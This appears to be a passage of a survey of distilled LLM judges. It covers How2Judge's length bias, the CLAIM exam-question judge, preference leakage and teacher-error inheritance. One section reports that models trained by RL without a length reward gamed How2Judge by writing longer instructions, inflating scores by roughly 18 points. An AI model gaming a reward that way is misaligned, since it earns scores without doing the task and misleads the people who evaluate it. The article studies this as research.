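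This is good evidence that GPT-5's first place isn't due to bias in its own student. But a bias changes the ranking only when it is larger than the gap between two models, so a two-point bonus for GPT-5 would have gone unnoticed. The check therefore can't rule out mild preference leakage, in which a student favours models related to its teacher.

The judge's preference for longer instructions is better documented. In early experiments, rewriting instructions in a wordier style could raise their score without changing the content. The researchers then told all generators to write one concise sentence per step, but the effect remained. A text that was longer by 10% of the reference's length had 10% to 20% higher odds of passing. For a generator that passes half the time, that amounts to about four percentage points, as much as the gap between GPT-5 and Claude. Some of the extra words may be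 useful details such as cooking times, so this may not all be bias.

### How2Judge as a training reward

Chang and colleagues also used How2Judge to train three small models by GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that J1 used. At each of 1,000 steps, the model in training wrote eight versions of the instructions for each of four goals. A version earned up to one point each for passing How2Judge, for correctly numbered steps and for a suitable length. If r is its length divided by the reference's, the length reward is

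R = 1 if |r − 1| ≤ 0.2, and otherwise R = exp(−5 · (|r − 1| − 0.2) / 0.8)

Instructions 10% longer than the reference get the full point, and instructions 53% longer get 0.13.

The table gives the share of instructions that passed before and after training, according to three judges.

| Model in training | How2Judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3% → 43.5% | 27.1% → 36.3% | 15.7% → 24.8% |
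| Qwen3 8B | 38.5% → 48.6% | 32.6% → 41.4% | 20.1% → 28.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 27.3% → 37.9% | 20.6% → 31.7% | 13.5% → 20.3% |

Scores rose by 10 to 13 points under How2Judge, and by 9 to 11 under GPT-5 and 7 to 9 under Gemini, the two outside judges. Gemini's result is more convincing than GPT-5's, because GPT-5 supplied How2Judge's training labels and may share its blind spots. Gemini's average gain was about 70% of How2Judge's, so some of the improvement may be specific to How2Judge, which gave the reward. But Gemini is also much stricter, and its gains were larger relative to its lower starting scores.

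How2Judge passed more instructions than its teacher, GPT-5, in every row, by 3 to 7 points. For OLMo before training, the difference means that GPT-5 would have failed at least a quarter of the instructions that How2Judge passed. The 200-item test gave little indication of this gap, since How2Judge passed 103 items there and GPT-5 passed 100. Scores from the two judges therefore don't belong on the same leaderboard, even though the judges agree on 90.5% of the test items.

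Preliminary runs without the length reward produced much higher scores. Qwen3 4B reached 54.4% with instructions 34% longer than the reference, and Qwen3 8B reached 67.0% with instructions 53% longer. The second score would put an 8B model almost level with GPT-5, which isn't credible. With the length reward, the 8B model scored 48.6%, so about 18 of the 28 points it gained without the reward probably came from length gaming. A bias that shifts an evaluation by a few points can do far more damage in training, because training keeps pushing the model toward whatever the judge rewards.

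It is less clear whether the remaining gains come from better instructions or from a style that the judges like. Chang and colleagues applied the same training to OLMo 3 7B at different stages of its pretraining. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the version from a tenth of the way through pretraining and 20.3 to the final one, which suggests that the model needs knowledge to benefit. They also trained Qwen3 8B on a single topic, reasoning that gains from format alone would carry over to every other topic. Training only on science raised the overall score by 9.4 points, nearly as much as the 10.1 from all 14 topics, while training only on food raised it by 5.6. By that reasoning, format may explain some of the science gain. Average scores on 12 other benchmarks rose slightly for all three models, so the training did no general harm.

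Fine-tuning on the reference instructions, without a judge, lowered the scores of three instruction-tuned models by 1 to 8 points. Chang and colleagues suggest that imitating one text per goal doesn't teach a model to avoid critical failures. Shorter outputs are another likely cause. OLMo 3 7B Instruct had the largest drop, from 30.2% to 22.1%, and its average output shrank from 102 tokens to 74. Based on the length effect the researchers measured for this model, the shorter outputs alone would lower its score to about 24%.

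### A judge of product relevance

*LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026) describes another student model with a single task, judging how well a product matches what a shopper wants. The student assigns each shopper-product pair to one of five tiers. If someone is looking for a particular blue running shoe in size 9, that shoe is an exact match, and the same shoe in red is only "similar".

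As with How2Judge, the developers used human labels to work out the criteria and a frontier model to apply them at scale, but they left much of the work of revising the criteria to an LLM. A frontier model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro labels examples that people have already labelled, and the system calculates a separate F1 for each tier so that poor results on rare tiers are visible even when results on common tiers are good. The LLM then refines its decision rules and tries again. After this loop, the developers adjust the rules further to match human judgment.

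The teacher uses the finished rules to label a large collection of pairs chosen to resemble real search results. The developers then fine-tune a much smaller LLM on these labels and deploy it as the judge. This student also learns from the teacher's rationales, which are built from a fixed list of attributes, such as brand or product type. These rationales keep some of the teacher's reasoning while using far fewer tokens than the thousands that ReVeR's teacher wrote for each judgment.

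### Small judges trained on human labels

A narrow task may not need a teacher model. Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B on human labels alone, and stored each parameter in 4 bits so the model could run on a single consumer graphics card. People wrote 97 questions about pages on the Singapore Prison Service website, seven small models answered each one, and experts scored the 679 answers from −2 to 2 on six criteria, such as accuracy and conciseness. Each answer received two sets of scores, and Wang and Lee kept both instead of requiring the experts to agree.

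To keep the student from memorising the small dataset, How2Judge added altered copies of the examples, with the instructions reworded, the question, source text and answer reordered, or randomly chosen tokens hidden. The student's agreement with the experts reached an alpha of 0.577, compared with 0.246 for GPT-5-mini, the best proprietary model, and 0.205 for GPT-5.2. Adding solved examples to the prompt cut GPT-5.2's alpha to 0.047.

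The 0.577 is probably too high. Wang and Lee split the data into training and test sets after making the altered copies, so copies of the same answer may have ended up in both. Versions trained without the copies scored only 0.43 to 0.44, which is still well above GPT-5-mini and may be closer to the student's real ability. Even these versions may have benefited from seeing other answers to the test questions during training. Wang and Lee also don't report how well the experts agreed with each other, so it is hard to say how good any of these scores are.

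The proprietary models also had a disadvantage that has little to do with judging ability. The example prompt in the paper names the six criteria but doesn't define the scores. If the GPT models received the same prompt, they had to guess how strict the experts were, while the student could learn this from hundreds of examples. A full rubric might have narrowed the gap considerably. Wang and Lee saw a similar gap on GoEmotions, a public set of texts labelled by emotion, where their student was right 82% of the time and the best GPT model 52%. Emotion labels also depend on the annotators' conventions, which are easier to learn from examples than from a short prompt.

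A few hundred expert labels may therefore be a better start than a frontier teacher when the task is narrow and the main difficulty is learning how a particular group applies its criteria. Covering How2Judge's 14 topics and 14 generators with expert labels would be much harder. Its 200 human-labelled items cost $3,600, and at that rate a training set of 73,000 would have cost about $1.3 million. Chang and colleagues didn't test whether a few thousand human labels would have been enough.

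Developers can also train their own teacher model. According to *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026), Apple's App Store search team had plenty of data on clicks and downloads but few expert judgments of whether an app matched a query. The team fine-tuned an in-house LLM on those judgments, then used it to produce millions more labels for training the search system. This approach still needs a large model for labelling, but that model learns the criteria from the company's own experts rather than another company's judge.

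## An exam-question judge that could not be copied

How2Judge matches its teacher model's verdict on nine items in ten. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to copy a commercial judge of school exam questions in much the same way. The attempt failed, although the student model was larger than How2Judge and was trained on about 40,000 verdicts.

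Their system, CLAIM, uses language models to write English questions for American schools, covering 755 curriculum standards in grades 1 to 12. Some questions are multiple choice, with one or several correct options. Others are fill-in-the-blank, for which the generator must also list every acceptable answer.

### The teacher and its verdicts

The teacher is an LLM-based evaluator that checks each question against more than 100 criteria. It combines the results into scores for dimensions such as factual accuracy, clarity and difficulty, and the weakest dimension limits the overall score. A question passes if its overall score is above 0.85. In one question for first graders, the evaluator flagged an explanation that described a capital B as having one round part instead of two.

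The student, Qwen2.5-14B, had to reproduce the verdict from the question and its answer key. Chen and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They held out whole batches of questions for testing because questions from one batch may resemble each other. The test questions still came from the same pipeline as the training questions, so unfamiliar material probably doesn't explain the result.

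The test set had 3,593 verdicts, and only 6.7% of them, about 241, were failures. A model that always answered "pass" would therefore agree with 93.3% of the verdicts.

### Precision, recall and F1

Since agreement says so little here, Chen and colleagues also measured how well the student finds failures. Recall is the share of the teacher's failures that the student also fails. Precision is the share of the student's failures that the teacher also failed. F1 combines them:

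F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A judge that fails every question has 100% recall but 6.7% precision, so its F1 is 0.13.

The researchers tried three recipes:

1. Verdict only. The student learned to output the teacher's scores and its pass/fail decision.
2. Oversampling. Each failing question appeared four times in the training data, which raises the share of failures from about 7% to 22%.
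3. Reasoning. The student learned to write out the teacher's full reasoning, apparently with the oversampling still in place.

The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Recipe | Failures caught, of 241 | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always pass | 0 | 0 | 0% | – | – | 93.3% |
| Verdict only | 20 | 16 | 8.3% | 55.6% | 0.14 | 93.4% |
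| Oversampling | 53 | 136 | 22.1% | 28.0% | 0.25 | 91.0% |
| Reasoning | 152 | 848 | 63.1% | 15.2% | 0.25 | 73.9% |

The verdict-only student always produced a well-formed verdict, but it passed almost every question. The reasoning student caught far more failures by flagging about 1,000 questions, but it agreed with the teacher much less often than a judge that always answers "pass" would.

Chen and colleagues conclude that oversampling improved the student's discrimination, because F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.25, and that adding the reasoning did not. But F1 also depends on how readily a judge fails a question. Signal detection theory has a measure that tries to separate the two:

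d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the recall, the false-alarm rate is the share of passing questions that the student marks as failing, and z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The three students have d′ values of about 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0, so the recipes seem to have changed how readily the student marks a question as failing, not how well it tells good questions from bad. Developers can get the same effect without retraining by changing the cutoff on the student's probability for "fail".

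The ranking of the recipes also depends on the measure. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of their accuracy on each class. By that measure the reasoning student is the best of the three, at 69% compared with 54% for the verdict-only student. The paper also advises checking the error rates for each class separately, which is much more informative here than any single score.

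### The authors' explanation

Chen and colleagues argue that a student model easily learns the form of its teacher's verdicts but has difficulty learning the boundary between good and bad questions. Language models learn by predicting the next word, so words that occur in similar contexts, such as "allegory" and "parable", get similar internal representations. Judging an answer key instead depends on the differences between such words, because the judge must decide whether both fit a particular blank.

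They support this with an untrained model, Qwen3-235B, which produced proper verdicts but accepted 99.7% of 300 sampled questions. On a larger sample with extra failures, it caught 8.3% of the questions the teacher had failed, the same recall as the verdict-only student.

They also point out that every student agreed with the teacher least on fill-in questions. This means little for the verdict-only student, which passed nearly everything, so its agreement on each format (89.6% on fill-in, 96.8% on single-answer multiple choice) is close to the share of that format that the teacher passed. The reasoning student's drop from 89.0% on single-answer multiple choice to 58.6% on fill-in is better evidence.

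A judge of fill-in questions constantly has to notice missing answers. An experiment in the team's companion paper, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why such questions might be so hard to judge. GPT-5.1 reviewed lists of words meant to meet a simple rule, such as containing a double letter, with all 15 candidate words in view. It caught 94% of the wrong words that the researchers had planted and 64% of the missing words. But it also proposed removing words from 64% of the correct lists and adding words to 54% of them. Its detection rate therefore exceeded its false-alarm rate by 30 points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the second difference could be chance.

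Still, the explanation can't hold for distillation in general, because How2Judge did learn its teacher's boundary from examples. Exam questions may be unusually hard to judge, or something else may have gone wrong.

### Rare failures, a small student and a leading prompt

If the training data had the same balance as the test data, it contained about 2,700 failing questions and 37,000 passing ones. A student model can then keep its training loss low by almost always answering "pass". *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes the same problem in a recommendation system's judges, which favoured the most common labels. The system's developers added examples of the rare labels from earlier rounds of human annotation, and accuracy on those labels improved.

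Another remedy is to change the loss. *DeepPrune* (2025) trained a small judge to predict whether two unfinished chains of reasoning will reach the same answer, as about 80% of its pairs do. Besides doubling the rarer examples, it used focal loss:

L = −α · (1 − p)^γ · log p

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the correct label, α sets the weight of each class, and γ controls how strongly the loss down-weights easy examples. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its usual loss, while one with p = 0.3 keeps 49%.

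Repeating every failure in the training data can backfire, however. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, trained a judge of how safely chatbots respond to vulnerable users. Its target was an average of three frontier models' scores, weighted using a psychologist's ratings. About 17% of the items were failures, and 92% of those involved bad advice or poor boundaries, such as encouraging the user to depend on the chatbot. When they tripled all the failures, the judge began to fail responses on those two criteria indiscriminately. Its agreement with the target on boundaries, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.55, down from 0.78 for the untrained model.

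Oversampling only the other kinds of failure brought this back to 0.74, and the finished student caught 49% of the target's failures, up from 22% before training. The test pool apparently included most of the training items, so these figures may be too high. They still suggest that a student can learn something from a few hundred failures, far fewer than the CLAIM student had. Chen and colleagues could also have collected new failures instead of copying old ones, since one of their weaker generators, MiniMax M2.5, failed on 40% of its fill-in questions.

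The student's size is a less convincing explanation, since How2Judge has only 8 billion parameters. Keeman and Keeman found that size made little difference to untrained judges from the same family. Qwen3 8B caught none of the failures in their test and Qwen3 14B caught 2%, while Gemma-4-26B, from Google, caught 31%. They attribute this to leniency learned in chat training. Qwen2.5-14B may have started with the same leniency, but Chen and colleagues don't report how it judged before training, and they didn't try a larger student.

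The reasoning student was also handicapped by an instruction in its prompt to look for flaws, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge caused some of the false alarms. A prompt can change how often a judge accepts answers without making it more accurate. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples that leaned toward acceptance pushed a judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human consensus, while its kappa stayed at about 0.2. Examples that leaned toward rejection had no such effect. That instruction can't explain why the other two students missed most of the failures.

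### A noisy teacher

The remaining possible cause is the teacher. Chen and colleagues had repeat verdicts from it for 2,778 questions, and the decision flipped on 2.6% to 6.6% of them, depending on the format. They therefore put the teacher's consistency at 93.4% to 97.4% and treat this as the level a good student should reach.

Those figures are high mainly because most verdicts are passes. In the companion paper, which separates the two classes, the teacher repeated 96% to 99% of its passes, but only 25% of its failures on fill-in questions and 41% to 42% on the other formats. If one run of the teacher were used to predict another run's verdicts, its recall on failures would therefore be about 25% on fill-in questions. Its precision would be about the same, because the two runs are interchangeable, so its F1 would be about 0.25 on fill-in questions and about 0.41 on the other formats. The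 best students had an F1 of 0.25 overall.

A student can do better than a second run of its teacher, because it can learn which questions the teacher tends to fail. There is a limit to this, though. Suppose the teacher fails question i with probability pᵢ. The expected number of failures is F = Σpᵢ, and the share that a second run repeats is c = Σpᵢ² / F. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a student that flags n questions catches at most √(n · c · F) failures on average, so for a large test set

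F1 ≤ 2 · √(n · c · F) / (n + F) ≤ √c

With c = 0.25 the limit is 0.50, and with c = 0.41 it is 0.64. Noise on this scale would make a near-perfect copy impossible, but it would still allow a student twice as good as the ones Chen and colleagues trained. The limit for their test set may also be higher. The repeated questions weren't a random sample, and the test set had a higher failure rate than the final production run, so its failures may have been clearer.

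Other judges often disagree with the teacher too. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B judge 390 questions without seeing the teacher's verdicts. They included 90 extra failures because a random sample would have contained very few. Gemini's kappa with the teacher was 0.43, GPT-5.1's was 0.33 and Qwen's was 0.12. After the researchers reweighted the results to match production failure rates, all three kappas were about 0.13.

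The drop occurs because false alarms outnumber real failures when failures are rare. GPT-5.1 caught 35% of the teacher's failures and rejected 7% of the questions the teacher passed. Among 1,000 questions with 22 failures, roughly the production rate, it would catch 8 and raise 70 false alarms.

This doesn't prove that the teacher is wrong, since Gemini and GPT-5.1 agreed with each other only slightly more than GPT-5.1 agreed with the teacher, at a kappa of 0.40. Disagreement alone also doesn't make a teacher hard to copy. The other judges used a different rubric, and a student can learn even unusual criteria if the teacher applies them consistently. The repeat verdicts are therefore stronger evidence for the noisy-teacher explanation than the kappa of 0.13.

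If the independent judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini, kept the same rates of catching failures and raising false alarms on the student's test set, each would have an F1 of about 0.3. So these two frontier models, which never trained on the teacher's verdicts, would predict them only slightly better than the 14B student, which trained on 40,000.

### The differences from How2Judge

| | CLAIM student | How2Judge |
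| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 14 billion | 8 billion |
| Training verdicts | About 40,000 | About 73,000 |
| Share of test items the teacher failed | 6.7% | 50% |
| What the judge decides | Whether the score on 100+ criteria is above 0.85 | Whether any mistake makes the instructions useless |
| Independent reference to compare with | No | Yes |
| Filter on the teacher's verdicts | None reported | Same verdict in two runs |
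| Teacher's kappa with others | 0.33 with GPT-5.1 and 0.43 with Gemini, with extra failures in the sample | About 0.66 with people |

A shortage of failing examples is a more plausible cause than the total number of verdicts. Failures were probably common in How2Judge's training data, because many of its examples came from weak or partly trained generators, though Chang and colleagues don't report how many examples failed. The total number of verdicts is unlikely to be the main cause, because How2Judge had less than twice as many, and JudgeLM's students already agreed with GPT-4 on more than three quarters of pairs after 3,500 examples.

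Class balance also affects the scores themselves. How2Judge failed 89 of the 100 test items that GPT-5, its teacher, failed and 8 of the 100 that GPT-5 passed, which gives it an F1 of 0.90 against GPT-5. With the same error rates on a test set like CLAIM's, it would catch about 214 of 241 failures and raise 268 false alarms. Its F1 would fall to 0.59, and even How2Judge would agree with its teacher less often (91.8%) than a judge that always answers "pass".

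The rarity of failures in the test set thus accounts for nearly half of the gap between 0.90 and 0.25. It can't account for the rest, because How2Judge's d′ is about 2.6, compared with 1.0 to 1.2 for the CLAIM students.

The clarity of the question and the quality of the teacher could both explain the remaining gap, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. How2Judge has reference steps that reveal what a set of instructions leaves out, while the CLAIM student has to identify the missing answers without them. An unclear question also makes a teacher less consistent, so the two causes may overlap. Chen and colleagues don't describe a filter like How2Judge's, and they had no independent labels like those used in label-blind distillation to check the teacher's verdicts.

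The teacher's repeat verdicts would allow a first test. If the student catches most of the questions that the teacher failed every time and misses mainly those on which its verdicts varied, noise is the main problem. If the student misses both kinds equally often, it never learned the boundary between passing and failing questions.

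## Errors, preferences and legal terms that come with the teacher

CLAIM's teacher was hard to copy partly because it contradicted itself. A consistent teacher is easier to copy, but so are its mistakes.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose two teachers each judge 1,000 pairs of answers and get 800 right. The first makes its 200 mistakes at random. The second always prefers a padded answer, and all its mistakes are on pairs where the worse answer is padded. A student of the second teacher learns to prefer padding, but a student of the first learns the correct verdicts if it has enough examples, because most of the labels are right and nothing in the pairs predicts which ones are wrong.

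| | Random mistakes | Predictable mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher matches people | 80% | 80% |
| Student matches teacher | 80% | 100% |
| Student matches people | 100% | 80% |

These are ideal cases, but a developer who measured only agreement with the teacher would choose the second student, which is the worse judge.

The same applies to scores. Suppose the teacher gives a certain kind of answer a fixed bonus b, plus random noise with standard deviation s. If the student learns the average of n such scores, its expected squared error is

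b² + s² / n

With b = 1 and s = 2, the error is 1.04 after 100 labels and 1.0004 after 10,000, because more labels reduce the noise but don't change the bonus.

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove a version of this for kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth curves to data and shrinks them toward zero. They construct problems in which the teacher shrinks its estimates too much. The error of a student that imitates this teacher stays above a fixed level, no matter how much data the teacher has or how well the student is tuned.

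Their remedy is to have the teacher estimate the student's errors instead of the answers:

1. The student makes predictions for items with known answers, and the developers calculate its errors.
2. They train the teacher to predict those errors and apply it to new, unlabelled items.
3. They correct the student's predictions on the new items by the estimated errors, refit the student and start again.

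Suppose the teacher halves everything it estimates and the true score is 8. An imitating student learns 4. In the new method, the teacher estimates the student's remaining error, and the student adjusts by that amount. A student that starts at 0 is off by 8, which the teacher estimates as 4, so the student moves to 4. It is then off by 4, which the teacher estimates as 2, so it moves to 6, then 7, then 7.5. Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that this method learns about as fast as any method could in the problems they construct. They also tested it on photographs, using deliberately small networks as teachers. It beat imitation when the new images were heavily distorted, but imitation was slightly better when they were nearly clean.

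The method is of little use for copying a hosted judge because it needs correct labels for some items and a teacher that developers can retrain every round, and an API usually offers neither. It also works best on a teacher that understates what it estimates. If a teacher adds one point to every estimate, it will also add a point when it estimates the errors, and the student will end up one point off in the other direction.

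### Evidence that students repeat their own teacher's mistakes

How2Judge repeated 27 of GPT-5's 34 errors. It may have learned them from GPT-5, its teacher, but some of those items may be hard for any model. Researchers need to train the same student without the teacher and compare the errors to distinguish between these explanations.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) made this comparison in particle physics. A jet tagger decides whether a spray of particles came from a top quark or from something more common, called background. The researchers distilled six teachers into five small students and also trained each student on the true labels alone. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's false alarms than the same student trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed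 about a background jet, a student was more likely to mistake it for a top-quark jet if its own teacher had, which can't be explained by some jets being hard for every model.

Distillation was still worthwhile, because it removed many more mistakes than it added. The main exception was the tenth of top-quark jets on which the teacher was least confident. Distillation pulled the student toward the teacher's errors on these jets, about half of which the teacher got wrong. The student trained without distillation did better than the teacher on them.

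Distilled judges probably inherit their teachers' errors too, since nothing in the mechanism depends on physics. But the jet taggers also learned from true labels, which had a weight of 30% in their training loss and could correct the teacher's mistakes. Most distilled judges learn only from the teacher's verdicts, so they may well inherit a larger share of its mistakes than the taggers did.

However, a student doesn't always inherit its teacher's errors. *ErrOPD* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the outputs and the teacher's probabilities guide its corrections. Within 42 training steps, Qwen3 students that already made an error in at least 0.11% of their samples were making it at least half as often as the teacher. A student that didn't make the error at the start didn't learn it. This does little to protect judges from common biases, because most base models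 already somewhat prefer long or polished answers.

### Preference leakage

A teacher's errors can also favour particular models. LLM judges tend to prefer their own answers, and Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, asked whether this preference extends to models trained on those answers. Developers often use one strong model to write training data and then to grade the result. Preference leakage is the inflation of a generator's score that occurs when the judge is related to the source, the model that wrote the generator's training data. The paper distinguishes three kinds of relation:

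- The judge and the source are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developers fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on that model's outputs.
- The two belong to the same family, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B and one of Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction tuning because the instruction-tuning data might have contained other models' outputs. The copies answered the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three source models judged their answers in pairs. The two copies in a pair differed only in which source model's answers they had learned from.

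Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the generator trained on model i's answers. The preference leakage score for models i and j is

PLS = ½ · [(W(i, i) − Mᵢ) / Mᵢ + (W(j, j) − Mⱼ) / Mⱼ]

where Mᵢ is the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j), and Mⱼ is the average of W(j, j) and W(j, i). Suppose GPT-4o gives the GPT-trained generator a win rate of 60% against the Gemini-trained one, while Gemini gives it 40%. The average is 50%, so the first term is (60 − 50) / 50 = 0.2. The second term is the same, and the score is 20%. For evenly matched generators, the score is therefore the gap between the win rates that the two judges give the same generator.

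The table shows the average over the two benchmarks.

| Sources, also used as judges | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but it appeared only in the pairs that included Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that each favors the other's student models as much as its own. Gemini might also cause most of the effect by itself. The score combines the two judges' shifts, so it can't show which judge is biased.

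The score also uses no human labels, so it can't distinguish a bias from a defensible difference in taste. A second test is better in this respect because it uses pairs that people had already judged. In each pair, one answer came from a relative of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. Li and colleagues calculated how often GPT-4 chose the relative's answer when people had preferred the other one, and subtracted how often it rejected the relative's answer when people had preferred it. The difference was 17.8 points. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a held-out set of labelled examples reduced it to 7.3, while changing the prompt didn't help.

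Closer relations produced more leakage in tests on the Mistral generators, with one source and one judge from each of OpenAI and Google.

| Relation between judge and source | Leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

In the second row, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers generated the training data for another Mistral model. The preference was almost as strong after this extra step.

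Leakage rose in proportion to the share of the training data made up of the source's answers, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared. Leakage was much weaker (5.2%) when the generator learned from the source's preferences by DPO instead of imitating its answers.

The judges favour generators trained on their own outputs, but they don't seem to recognise them. When asked to identify those generators' answers, they did about as well as random guessing. The answers do carry recognisable traces, since a small text classifier could identify which of the three sources a generator had learned from with 82.4% accuracy. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

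Familiarity also seems to matter in newer judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared the support each candidate received from a judge in its own family with the support it received from other judges. Judges in every family tested gave extra support to their own family's candidates. Accounting for how probable the text was under each judge reduced this effect by 61%, though a significant part remained.

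### Does a distilled judge favour its teacher's relatives?

Suppose a developer trains a judge on GPT-5's verdicts and uses it to compare two chatbots, one of which was trained on GPT-5's answers. The judge may favour that chatbot because both learned from GPT-5. Li and colleagues' definition of inheritance covers this case, but they tested only the reverse, where the model that generated a chatbot's training data had itself been trained on the judge's outputs. We can therefore only infer that a distilled judge favours chatbots trained on its teacher's outputs.

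In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether distilled judges favor their teacher's answers. They trained Mistral 7B on verdicts and rationales from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, then tested the students on pairs of answers from OffsetBias. In these pairs, the worse answer was deliberately generated with GPT-4, for example by giving it a misleading instruction, and the better answer came from another model. The student trained by GPT-4 chose correctly on only 18.2% of the pairs, compared with 26.9% for the one trained by GPT-3.5 and 32.2% for Mistral before training. On ordinary human preferences, GPT-4's student did slightly better than GPT-3.5's.

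The bad answers in this test are also polished, and even the untrained model did much worse than random guessing. GPT-4's student may therefore have learned to favor vivid, detailed writing in general rather than GPT-4's writing in particular. The distinction hardly matters for a leaderboard, because a chatbot that imitates GPT-4's style would benefit either way.

Some of the bias came from the rationales. Liu and colleagues repeated the training using only examples where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had given the same verdict. The two students then had identical labels and different rationales, yet GPT-4's student scored 18.0% and GPT-3.5's scored 23.0%. Training on verdicts alone might avoid this part of the bias, though the study didn't test that.

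How2Judge's self-preference check didn't include generators trained on GPT-5's outputs, so it doesn't show whether the judge favors them. A direct test would need two copies of one generator, each trained on a different vendor's answers, and a control judge unrelated to either vendor. The rule used in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) would suit this test. It flags a bias only if the judge differs from the control judge in the predicted direction and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

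### Teachers from different vendors

An obvious remedy is to combine several teachers. Liu and colleagues tried a few ways to combine GPT-4 with a second teacher. The middle column shows average accuracy over six ordinary benchmarks.

| Training of the Mistral 7B student | Ordinary benchmarks | OffsetBias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4 | 74.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, data mixed | 73.7% | 19.4% |
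| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two students merged | 76.1% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, AGDe-Judge | 77.1% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 7B, data mixed | 74.7% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 7B, two students merged | 76.8% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 7B, AGDe-Judge | 77.1% | 37.3% |

Liu and colleagues simply mixed the data from two teachers. Adding a second OpenAI teacher to GPT-4 barely helped, but adding a small Qwen model removed the damage that training on GPT-4 had done. The student trained on Qwen's data alone scored 36.0% on OffsetBias, so the improvement is partly due to Qwen being a less biased teacher.

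AGDe-Judge, Liu and colleagues' own method, trains a helper model on the examples both teachers agree on, then uses it to discard examples where the gap in quality looks small. The second teacher then lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's rationale to take them into account. This method gave the best results with either second teacher. Averaging the parameters of two students, as Prometheus 2 does with its two formats, takes much less work and did nearly as well when the second teacher was Qwen, but with GPT-3.5 it scored about ten points lower than AGDe-Judge on OffsetBias. With AGDe-Judge, GPT-3.5 did slightly better than Qwen on that test, so the second teacher doesn't have to come from another vendor if the developers filter and rewrite the data.

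Averaging teachers' scores also dilutes a preference without removing it. Suppose three teachers from different vendors each give a one-point bonus to generators in their own family. In the average, generators from each of the three families get a bonus of a third of a point. Comparisons among those families are now fair, but a generator from any other family is still at a disadvantage.

Teachers from different companies may also be less independent than they look. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that many models have learned from other models' outputs, so their agreement may reflect a shared origin. The near-zero leakage score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 would fit this explanation but doesn't prove it.

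### Test sets that no teacher has labelled

Mixing teachers can reduce inherited errors, but developers need independent labels to find out how many remain. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to test small safety filters. These filters are closely related to LLM judges and decide whether a prompt is unsafe and in which of seven ways. The teacher, Meta's open Llama Guard 3 8B, labelled about 97,000 training prompts. The labels for a separate test set of 6,361 prompts came from other sources.

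The developers compared a normalised form of every prompt and deleted the training copy of any that appeared in both sets. They also reserved 600 harmless prompts for testing, many worded to look dangerous, because the existing safety benchmarks they used contained only unsafe prompts and couldn't be used to measure false alarms.

The smallest student that generates text wrongly flagged 3.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for its teacher. A test set labelled by the teacher could not have shown this improvement, because the teacher's labels would have counted as correct. Cruz Filho and colleagues also used the test set to choose the teacher, Llama Guard, from several candidates, so its scores may be slightly inflated. Choosing the teacher on one set of labels and comparing it with the students on another would have avoided this problem.

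If human labels are too expensive, a developer can at least use a different model for the final evaluation. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) trained ranking models on one judge's scores and evaluated them with another's. A large ranker trained on the first judge scored 0.577 out of 1 under the second, while a smaller model distilled from that ranker scored 0.771. The paper suggests that the large ranker had learned quirks of the first judge that the second didn't share. Evaluating with the first judge could have hidden this. But two LLM judges can have the same bias, so this check is weaker than one with human labels.

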